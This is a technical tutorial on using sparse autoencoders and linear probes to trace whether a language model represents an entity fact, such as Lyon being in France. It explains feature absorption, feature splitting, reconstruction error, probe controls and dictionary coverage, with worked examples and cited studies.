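# Tracing facts about entities with sparse autoencoders: absorption, splitting and reconstruction error

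## How a sparse autoencoder is used to trace a fact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a set of thousands or millions that it learned in training. Many of those directions match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so researchers use SAEs to trace a fact through a language model. For example, they run a prompt that names a city and look layer by layer for the direction that represents the city's country.

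Suppose a researcher does this for Lyon. Among the units of the SAE she finds one that fires on Paris, Marseille and Bordeaux, and she labels it "France". She runs the prompt "Lyon is a city in the country of", reads the unit at some layer L, and finds it at zero. She concludes: *at layer L the model does not yet represent that Lyon is in France.*

She observed one unit of the SAE but drew a conclusion about the model. Her conclusion follows only if the unit fires whenever the model represents the country, and this kind of assumption often fails for SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested a much simpler property, the first letter of a word, by comparing the best single SAE unit for each letter with a linear classifier trained on the same activations. None of the SAEs tested matched the classifier.

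### The activation at the entity token

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write what layer $\ell$ does to the vector at position $i$ as an addition:

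$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and $m$ is the output of the MLP sublayer, which processes each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one position and one layer is the activation the researcher feeds to the SAE.

In a model that produces text from left to right, the activation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the words "is a city in the country of" cannot affect the activation at "Lyon". If that activation encodes France, the model added it without using those words, along with whatever else it retrieved about the city. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, early MLP sublayers add many attributes to the representation of a name's last token, and attention heads in later layers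 extract the one needed to complete the prompt. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example in which MLP layers at the second token of "Michael Jordan" first combine the two names into a representation of one person, then add what the weights store about him, such as that he plays basketball.

This is why researchers read the trace at the entity token, usually the last token of the name. It also means the claim about Lyon applies only to layer L *at that token*. Saying "not yet" further assumes that the country wasn't represented there at an earlier layer, but it may have been. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) reports that knowledge about a city moves away from the city token after layer 7 in that model.

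### Directions, superposition and probes

The working assumption behind SAEs is that activations represent things, such as countries, linearly. Under this assumption, a *feature*, meaning a property that the model itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the length of the activation along that direction gives the strength of the property. Beckmann compares each direction to a slider that the layers push up or down.

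There are probably far more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains this packing, known as superposition, by sparsity: only a few features are active on any one token, so a network can tolerate some overlap between directions. Because of this overlap, measuring the length of an activation along the "France" direction also picks up small contributions from features unrelated to France.

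A *linear probe* is the standard way to find such a direction without an SAE. The researcher collects activations at the last token of many city names, labels each city as French or not, and fits a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression. The fitted weight vector, scaled to length one, is the probe direction $p$. The projection $p \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends in the "French city" direction.

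A probe may have learned to recognise French-looking names, in which case $p$ is not a direction for the country. Even a good probe shows only that the country can be read from the activation, not that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this difference with a probe that classifies statements as true or false in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked SAE units by their alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing units that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of units that ranked high only on alignment flipped 6%. So "represent", in the claim about Lyon, can mean that the country is linearly readable at that place or, in a stronger sense, that the model uses it there to answer. Denying that the country is even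 readable is the more sweeping claim, so most errors in interpreting a silent unit show up there first.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE works in two steps. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which most current work shares, they are:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

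The first line, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero. Each number $f_i$ is the activation of one *latent*, a unit of the SAE. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each $f_i$ by that latent's decoder direction $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$), sums the results and adds a constant vector to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Older papers, including that of Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both the units of the SAE and the properties in the model. Chanin and colleagues call the units "latents" and keep "feature" for the properties. This distinction is essential for a claim like the one about Lyon, where the difficulty is that a latent may not match a feature.

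The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In the simplest SAEs it is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLUs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines these SAEs. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

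For a single latent the encoder reduces to

$$f_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. To call the "France" latent silent is to say that this one sum did not clear its threshold. The vector $w_i$, with which the latent reads, is a different set of parameters from $d_i$, with which it writes. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, start each decoder as a copy of its encoder and then let the two drift apart in training. A latent can therefore have a decoder direction that points squarely at France, and still return zero on an activation with plenty of France in it, if something else in Lyon's activation lowers $w_i \cdot x$.

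Training adjusts all these parameters to make a loss small over a very large number of activations. In its basic form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The decoder directions keep a fixed length during training. Otherwise, shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. TopK SAEs omit the second term because their activation function already limits how many latents can fire.

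Neither term in the loss involves France, any other named property, or what the model later does with the activation. Researchers hope that the model's own features are sparse, so that the sparse reconstruction with the lowest loss will use them. This is reasonable, but the loss does not enforce it. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE that fires a single latent on each input could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. Such an SAE might have a latent for Lyon in this exact prompt but none for France.

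Two numbers describe how close a real SAE comes to that extreme. *Width* is the number of latents, which is also the size of the *dictionary*, the set of decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons, and some dictionaries in Gemma Scope have about a million. *L0* is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Karvonen and colleagues tested values from 20 to 1,000 and name 20 to 200 as the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. With a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 80, about one latent in 800 is active on a typical token. Because latents are normally zero, a zero alone is very weak evidence of anything.

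What the SAE fails to rebuild is the *error term*:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

The reconstruction error can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* chose the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer and measured the fraction of activation variance that the reconstruction missed on the paper's own task prompts. This fraction ran from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. These figures are for the whole activation, so the share of a particular fact that lies in the error could be much higher or lower.

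### Where the signal can sit

Since the error term is by definition whatever the reconstruction lacks, every activation splits exactly into

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with the probe direction $p$ gives the identity on which the checks for a silent latent rest:

$$p \cdot x = p \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(p \cdot d_i) + p \cdot e$$

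The left side is the strength of the country signal in the model's activation, which doesn't depend on the SAE. The right side shows where that signal ends up in the SAE's decomposition. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any direction $p$ and any SAE, well trained or not. It therefore can't correct a bad probe. If $p$ tracks French-looking names instead of the country, the right side breaks down the signal for French-looking names.

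Published work mostly uses only parts of the identity. Tiwari and colleagues approximate the output of their probe as the sum over latents, leaving out the bias and the error. Their SAE reconstructed the original activations fairly well, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 and a normalized squared error of 0.21, but neither number measures the size of the omitted part along the probe direction. Karvonen and colleagues compare the sum over a few chosen latents with the full projection $p \cdot x$ to detect cases where the expected latents account for too little of it.

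Each latent's contribution is the product of how strongly it fires and how well its decoder direction aligns with $p$. Searching by alignment alone can therefore miss a latent that contributes a lot. For example, Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short". Another latent, which fires on forms of the word "short", has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

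The bias term needs a little care. It is the same for every input, so it cannot distinguish Lyon from Osaka, but it does shift the total, and a non-French city will not in general have a projection of zero. Subtracting the average over a set of non-French cities (marked with a bar) removes it:

$$p \cdot (x_{\text{Lyon}} - \bar{x}) = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{Lyon}} - \bar{f}_i\right)(p \cdot d_i) + p \cdot (e_{\text{Lyon}} - \bar{e})$$

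This version is also exact, and it is better for judging how much a given latent contributes to the *difference* between Lyon and other cities.

The table below applies the first version of the identity to invented numbers. In each row the researcher uses an SAE to read the same layer of the same model, and the rows differ in where the signal for France ends up.

| Case | "France" latent | Other latents about France | "Lyon" latent | Unrelated latents | Bias | Error | Total $p \cdot x$ |
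|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected latent fires | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Concept is split | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Concept is absorbed | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| SAE misses the signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Country is absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The "France" latent is zero in four of the five rows, so a researcher who looks only at that latent cannot tell those rows apart. Of the four, only the row with a total of 1.0 supports the claim that the model does not yet represent the country. Real activations will often mix the cases, with part of the signal in a second latent and part in the reconstruction error.

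*Feature splitting* occurs when a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary is divided among several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found an instance in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". *Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries its direction there, as happened with "short". Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption wherever one property implies another, and give India and Asia as an example. Such implications are common in facts about places, since anything in Lyon is also in France and in Europe. *Reconstruction error* is the part of the activation that the latents don't reproduce, and it can contain some or all of a fact.

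Splitting and absorption can be hard to tell apart in practice. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script that did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", while a second latent specific to Arabic script did fire there. This could be called a division of labour or a gap in the first latent. Either way, a researcher who read only the first latent would have wrongly concluded that the model failed to detect the Arabic in those five places.

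The identity suggests an order for checking the claim about Lyon:

1. Train a probe for the country on the activations themselves and read off $p \cdot x$ for Lyon. If the total is no higher than for cities outside France, there is no signal along $p$ for the SAE to have misplaced.
2. Find out whether the dictionary has a latent for France at all, and whether several latents share the concept.
3. Where the general latent is silent, look for a more specific one that contributes along $p$, and test whether it has absorbed the country.
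4. Compute $p \cdot e$, the part of the signal in the error term.
5. Swap the values of the candidate latents between prompts about different cities, and see whether the model's answer changes with them. This is the step that bears on the stronger sense of "represent".
6. Compare layers last. Each layer has its own SAE, with its own dictionary, L0 and error, so a latent that appears at layer 12 and not at layer 10 may reflect a change of dictionary and no change in what the model represents.

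## Checking without the autoencoder whether the fact is there

An inactive "France" latent is consistent with four of the five cases in the table above, and only the total $p \cdot x$ distinguishes the case where the country is absent from the other three. The researcher must find $p$ without the SAE, because using the decoder direction of the "France" latent would carry any error in the SAE's representation of France over into the check. The check must also be able to come out positive, so it starts from a fact that the model has been shown to have.

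### Whether the model can state the fact

If the model does not complete "Lyon is a city in the country of" with "France", a latent may be inactive simply because the model has not learned the fact. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate single attributes of an entity, therefore generally keeps only the entities whose attributes the model predicts correctly. It lists 3,552 cities, with the country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude of each.

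One correct completion is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact, because a model that outputs "France" for every city in western Europe also gets Lyon right. It helps to use several phrasings and to include cities just across the French border, such as Geneva and Turin.

A correct answer shows that the weights store the association and that the model retrieved it somewhere during the run, but not where. Beckmann distinguishes the association stored in the weights, which is there whatever the input, from its presence in the activations, which requires something in the input to trigger it. The claim about Lyon concerns the activations.

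A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the fact is absent. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Which token to read

Many names span several tokens, and researchers usually choose the last one because it is the first position with access to the whole name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "Space Needle". At "Space", the model cannot yet add information about Seattle, since the next word might be "Jam" or "Station".

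How a model joins the pieces of a name is less clear. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a two-stage process in early layers, where attention brings in a signal from the preceding pieces and the MLP combines it with the current piece. But that work used artificially split words that normally have a single token. Whether the same process applies to proper names that always take several tokens remains open.

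The convention also has exceptions. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a prompt about the World Serpent of Norse myth in which the model's attention went mainly to the alias "Jörmungandr", but apparently not to the last token of that name. Reading every token of the name and the one or two after it takes little compute, and a claim that the fact is absent is weaker if it rests on the last token alone.

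### Training a probe that has not memorised the cities

A probe can overfit. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, unless the points are specially arranged. Activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe could perfectly separate all 3,552 RAVEL cities into two randomly assigned groups.

Perfect training accuracy is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six small training sets at each of a model's 28 layers and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations of training set and layer, including 26 of 28 layers for a dataset about cities. The labels were real, so some of that separation may be genuine, but training accuracy can't show how much.

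Testing on held-out examples removes the simplest form of the problem, in which a probe memorizes arbitrary labels. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes trained on 1,000 activations with random labels performed at chance under cross-validation, with accuracy no higher than 53% at any layer of the three models. The same method separated two real conditions with at least 99% accuracy.

Held-out *prompts* are not enough, though. Suppose each city appears in ten prompts and the researcher splits the prompts at random. Lyon then turns up in both training and test data, and the probe can score well by recognising Lyon and recalling its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this kind of memorising can go. They gave every word type a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. A probe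 can only learn such a *control task* by memorising words. They define *selectivity* as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This difference is the main argument for using a linear probe here. Stronger weight decay and fewer training examples also raised selectivity in some settings, but dropout did not do so reliably.

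For facts about entities, the remedy is to split the data by entity. Huang and colleagues put 50% of the entities in the training set and 25% in each of the development and test sets. With a clean split, a control that assigns each city a random label should give chance accuracy on the test cities, because learning Marseille's label doesn't help predict Lyon's. If the control's accuracy is above chance, the split leaks, perhaps because one city appears under two spellings.

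Even with a clean split, a probe can pass the test on unseen cities by learning spellings common in French names, such as "-ville" and "Saint-". A control with random labels doesn't detect this, because randomizing the labels also destroys the link between spelling and country. The control has to target the shortcut that the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probe could exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences alone.

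For Lyon, this suggests training a second classifier on the spelling of the names and measuring how much the activation probe adds. The most informative test cases are cities whose spelling doesn't match their country. Baton Rouge, Lausanne and Trois-Rivières have French names but are outside France, while Strasbourg and Ajaccio are in France but have names that don't look French. If the probe classifies Baton Rouge as being in France, it is measuring something other than the country.

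*Excess Separability* notes that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point, which is weak evidence that it is absent. Some facts may never take a linear form at the entity token. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), linear maps from a company's representation reproduced GPT-J's answer about its CEO in less than 6% of cases, even though GPT-J gave the right CEO for 69 companies. Before treating a null result at layer L as meaningful, the researcher should show that the same probe recipe finds the country of the same cities at some other layer.

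### How recall proceeds through the model

Where else to look for a fact depends on how the model retrieves it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mapped this with causal tracing. They added noise to GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored the clean activation at a single position and layer and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 activation at the last subject token recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring activations in the last layers at the prompt's final token also had strong effects.

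Geva and colleagues traced the route between these two regions by blocking attention from the final position to the subject. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. They also cancelled the updates to the subject token over ten layers at a time. Cancelling the early MLP updates reduced the number of subject-related words they could read from the token by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention updates. These measurements are the evidence for the two stages, early enrichment and later extraction.

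The balance between MLPs and attention differs in other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on MLPs.

The picture of a fact arriving at a definite layer has since become less tidy. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers an entity's representation must actually pass through. They used 2,000 prompts per model, all answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Their procedure has three steps:

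1. Copy the entity's activations at some layer into all later layers, so that the entity receives no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the path.
2. Below that layer, send the entity's representation through as few layers as possible. Fill the skipped layers with activations from a matching prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose answer would be "English". Each layer that the answer still requires belongs to the path.
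3. Repeat the search without the upper limit from step 1, to see whether a different set of layers can do the same work.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
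| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The redundancy is clear in both models. The skipping is much stronger in Qwen than in LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths skip nothing, so only a minority are "non-contiguous". The search is greedy and probably misses many paths, so the measured redundancy is a lower bound. But the alternative paths appeared under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model uses them in an ordinary run.

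The copying test doesn't establish that a probe should find the attribute at the layer in the first row. The frozen representation might encode little more than the identity "Angela Merkel", with a later attention head supplying "German" as it reads the token. Such heads seem to exist. Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights link the subject to the attribute in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39.3% of those cases in GPT-J. If the model looks up a city's country in this way, a probe might never be able to read the country at the city token.

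### When the fact is at another token

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the layers on a path only transform the entity's representation or must also pass information to later tokens. At least one layer had to pass information on in 50.1% of the primary paths in LLaMA and 63.8% in Qwen. In about 15% of all paths, this was necessary as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because they did not expect the attribute to exist yet. Those layers may therefore transmit the entity's identity, and the attribute may form elsewhere.

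A further test used another entity's activations in all layers before the end of the path and the finished representation only from there upward. LLaMA lost the correct answer on 44.5% of its prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. In these cases, later tokens presumably depended on information they normally take from the original entity in the earlier layers, or had picked up conflicting information about the other entity.

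A fact that is missing at one token may thus have moved to another, as with cities in GPT-2 small. The researcher should run the probe at each layer and position, from the tokens of the name to the end of the prompt. Each position needs its own probe, because a direction fitted at "Lyon" may not work at "of". If the country is readable at layer L from "is" but not from "Lyon", the claim that it is missing at the entity token can still be true, but the broader claim that the model does not represent the country at that layer is false.

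### The logit lens as a second readout

The *logit lens* needs no training data. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation, as if no layers remained:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(x)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $z$ scores every token as the next word. The row for "France" works as a probe direction, and because it isn't fitted to a list of cities, it can't memorise their labels. A high score for "France" at "Lyon" therefore helps confirm a probe result.

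A low lens score is much weaker evidence, because the lens can miss a signal that a probe finds if the vocabulary row and the probe direction differ. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports an extreme case from a counting task. A linear probe tracked the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), while the lens, applied to the same activations, gave the right number at most 23.4% of the time. Those activations were averaged over several positions, so they don't correspond to any single token, but even at the position where the model writes its answer, the lens was right at most 41.6% of the time.

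The lens is particularly weak at early layers, because activations there are not yet in the format that the output step uses. In Gemma-2-9B, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that a linear probe usually detected the answer to an analogy at earlier layers than the lens did. The lens is also harder to use at the entity token, because the model is predicting the word after "Lyon" there, and the country is one attribute among many. Geva and colleagues found that the correct attribute had an average rank of 999.5 in the lens's ranking at the subject token, at the layers where attention was extracting it. That is within the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but anyone who reads only the top 50 would conclude that the attribute is missing.

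The *tuned lens* reduces the format problem by learning a separate correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output, but it doesn't always help. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of task and model. The logit lens found the answer in 61, and the tuned lens found it in one more. A small nonlinear probe found it in another five, and none of the three found it in the remaining five.

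### Decodable, used, and having a latent

A property can be readable at one layer but have its effect at a very different one. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of research discussions and probed for how expert its partner was, using four levels, so chance accuracy was 25%. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took the difference in activation between an expert and a less expert partner and added it at various layers. This produced 1% of the full effect on a readout at the last layer when added at layer 8, and 86% when added at layer 36. The probe could read little in the layers where the effect was strongest. The study covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and the model infers expertise gradually, unlike a city's country.

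The second half of that result matters for claims that a fact is absent, and it has a parallel in image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. So a model may use an activation even when a probe fails on it.

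Whether the SAE has a latent for the country is a separate matter again. Three claims about Lyon at layer L therefore need three kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What supports it | What does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The country is decodable | A probe finds it for unseen cities and clearly beats the spelling baseline | A correct answer from the model |
| The model uses it there | Changing that part of the activation changes the answer | High probe accuracy |
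| It has a latent of its own | One latent fires on French cities in general and on little else | Either of the results above |

If a well-controlled probe can decode France from Lyon's activation even though the latent is zero, the problem is in the dictionary or the choice of latent.

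## Choosing the dictionary: split concepts and entities without a latent

The dictionary may have no latent for France, or several that each cover part of the concept. Width and L0 strongly affect which happens.

### Why rare concepts go without a latent

The training loss favours common features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show this for an idealized case in which features don't overlap and each is either present at a fixed strength or absent. If no latent represents feature $i$, the SAE incurs a reconstruction loss of 1 each time the feature occurs. A dedicated latent removes that loss but adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$. If the feature occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the latent therefore saves

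$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

on average. With $N$ latents available, the lowest loss comes from assigning them to the $N$ most common features, and a wider dictionary reaches further down the list.

Real features also differ in strength. Representing a feature that changes the activation only slightly does little to reduce reconstruction loss, so by the same reasoning a heavy sparsity penalty can leave that feature without a latent even if it is common. This is one way a dictionary with a low L0 can miss an attribute that it is wide enough to include.

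Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model and checked each concept as follows:

1. Run a prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and take the five most active latents at the final token.
2. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five fires on.
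3. Have a human rater judge whether any explanation specifically picks out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest SAE, with 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be higher, because they looked at only five latents per name and relied on a model's explanations. The SAE also covers only one layer. Still, someone tracing facts about places may search a very large dictionary and find no latent for a place the model knows.

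Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned elements did not. Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was roughly the same in all four.

A dictionary became more than 50% likely to include a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of *alive* latents. A latent counts as alive if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies this rule to the three SAEs.

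| Latents | Dead | Alive | Even chance of a latent, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The largest SAE has eight times the width of the middle one but only a little over four times as many alive latents, so width alone overstates its coverage. By the same rule, an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

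The frequencies are rough. Templeton and colleagues counted a name wherever it stood between two spaces, so the count for the element lead includes the verb. They also couldn't tell whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's training text matters, because the two mixtures were very similar.

Suppose "Lyon" occurs once in two million tokens. If the rule carries over to other models, a dictionary of 16,000 latents is far too small to have a latent for Lyon, and even one with a million latents has less than a 50% chance of having one. The attribute "in France" applies to every French city and to much other text, so it should get a latent in a far smaller dictionary. A small dictionary is then more likely to have a latent for "in France" but none for Lyon. However, Templeton and colleagues tested concepts with their own names, not attributes such as "in France".

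A latent labelled "France" may not represent that attribute either. The 34-million SAE has latents for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, many of which fire both on the country's name and on descriptions of the country. A "Belgium" latent that does both may still not fire on Ghent. The researcher has to show that the "France" latent fires on other French cities before drawing any conclusion from a zero on Lyon.

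Conversely, a concept without a latent may still be in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, the SAE's reconstruction may still contain information about the boroughs that lack their own latents. Summing the latents' contributions along a probe direction could test this.

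### Finding a split with k-sparse probing

Wider SAEs also split concepts that already had a latent. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, one latent for San Francisco at the smallest width corresponds to two at the middle width and eleven at the largest. The two larger SAEs also have a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so some of the extra width went to new concepts.

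Chanin and colleagues found a small, clear case of splitting between lowercase "l" and capital "L" in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on the lowercase letter, even in the "la" in the middle of "naplaćuje", while latent 7657 fires on the capital, as at the start of "Louise". Both align with the probe for the letter L.

Chanin and colleagues don't regard such splits as necessarily a problem, since the parts are easy to identify. The researcher does need to know that there is more than one part. Their test uses *k-sparse probing*, which trains a classifier on only $k$ latents, and scores it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

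$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The test has four steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Rank the latents by the size of their weights.
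3. Train an ordinary logistic regression on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on up to 15. Measure F1 on held-out data each time.
4. Count a split each time an added latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

F1 jumped for the letter L when the second latent was added, but stayed nearly flat for N. Chanin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.03 after inspecting curves like these, in which splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. They also found more splits in sparser SAEs.

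Suppose, for example, that an SAE splits the concept "in France" by type of city and by context. The test set has 100 names of cities in France and 300 of cities elsewhere, each preceded by some text.

| $k$ | Latent added | French cities found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small French towns | 55 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | |
| 2 | Large French cities in travel writing | 80 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
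| 3 | French cities in football reports | 88 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Text about French politics | 90 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The second and third latents pass the threshold and the fourth doesn't, so the concept is split across three latents. A researcher who read only the first would miss 45 of the 100 French cities. F1 rises here because recall improves, as it should when a concept is split. If F1 had risen because the second latent removed false alarms, the first latent would have been a poor match for the concept.

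In the prompt "Lyon is a city in the country of", no text comes before "Lyon", so the activation at that token contains no information about travel writing or football. The second and third latents could both be inactive there, even though they fire on Lyon elsewhere. The test data should therefore include cities in the same position as in the prompt under study.

The threshold also excludes latents that fire on a single city. A fourth latent that fired only on Lyon would raise the number of French cities found from 88 to 89 and F1 by about 0.006, far below the threshold of 0.03. The test would not count this latent, even though it might carry the entire country signal for Lyon. A search for splits therefore can't replace a search for absorption.

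### What L0 does to precision and recall

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues also took the latent whose encoder direction aligned best with the probe, and measured its precision and recall across the Gemma Scope SAEs. At low L0, these latents tended to have high precision and low recall. When one fired, the token usually began with that letter, but it missed many other tokens that did. At high L0, the pattern reversed. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal because the results varied by letter.

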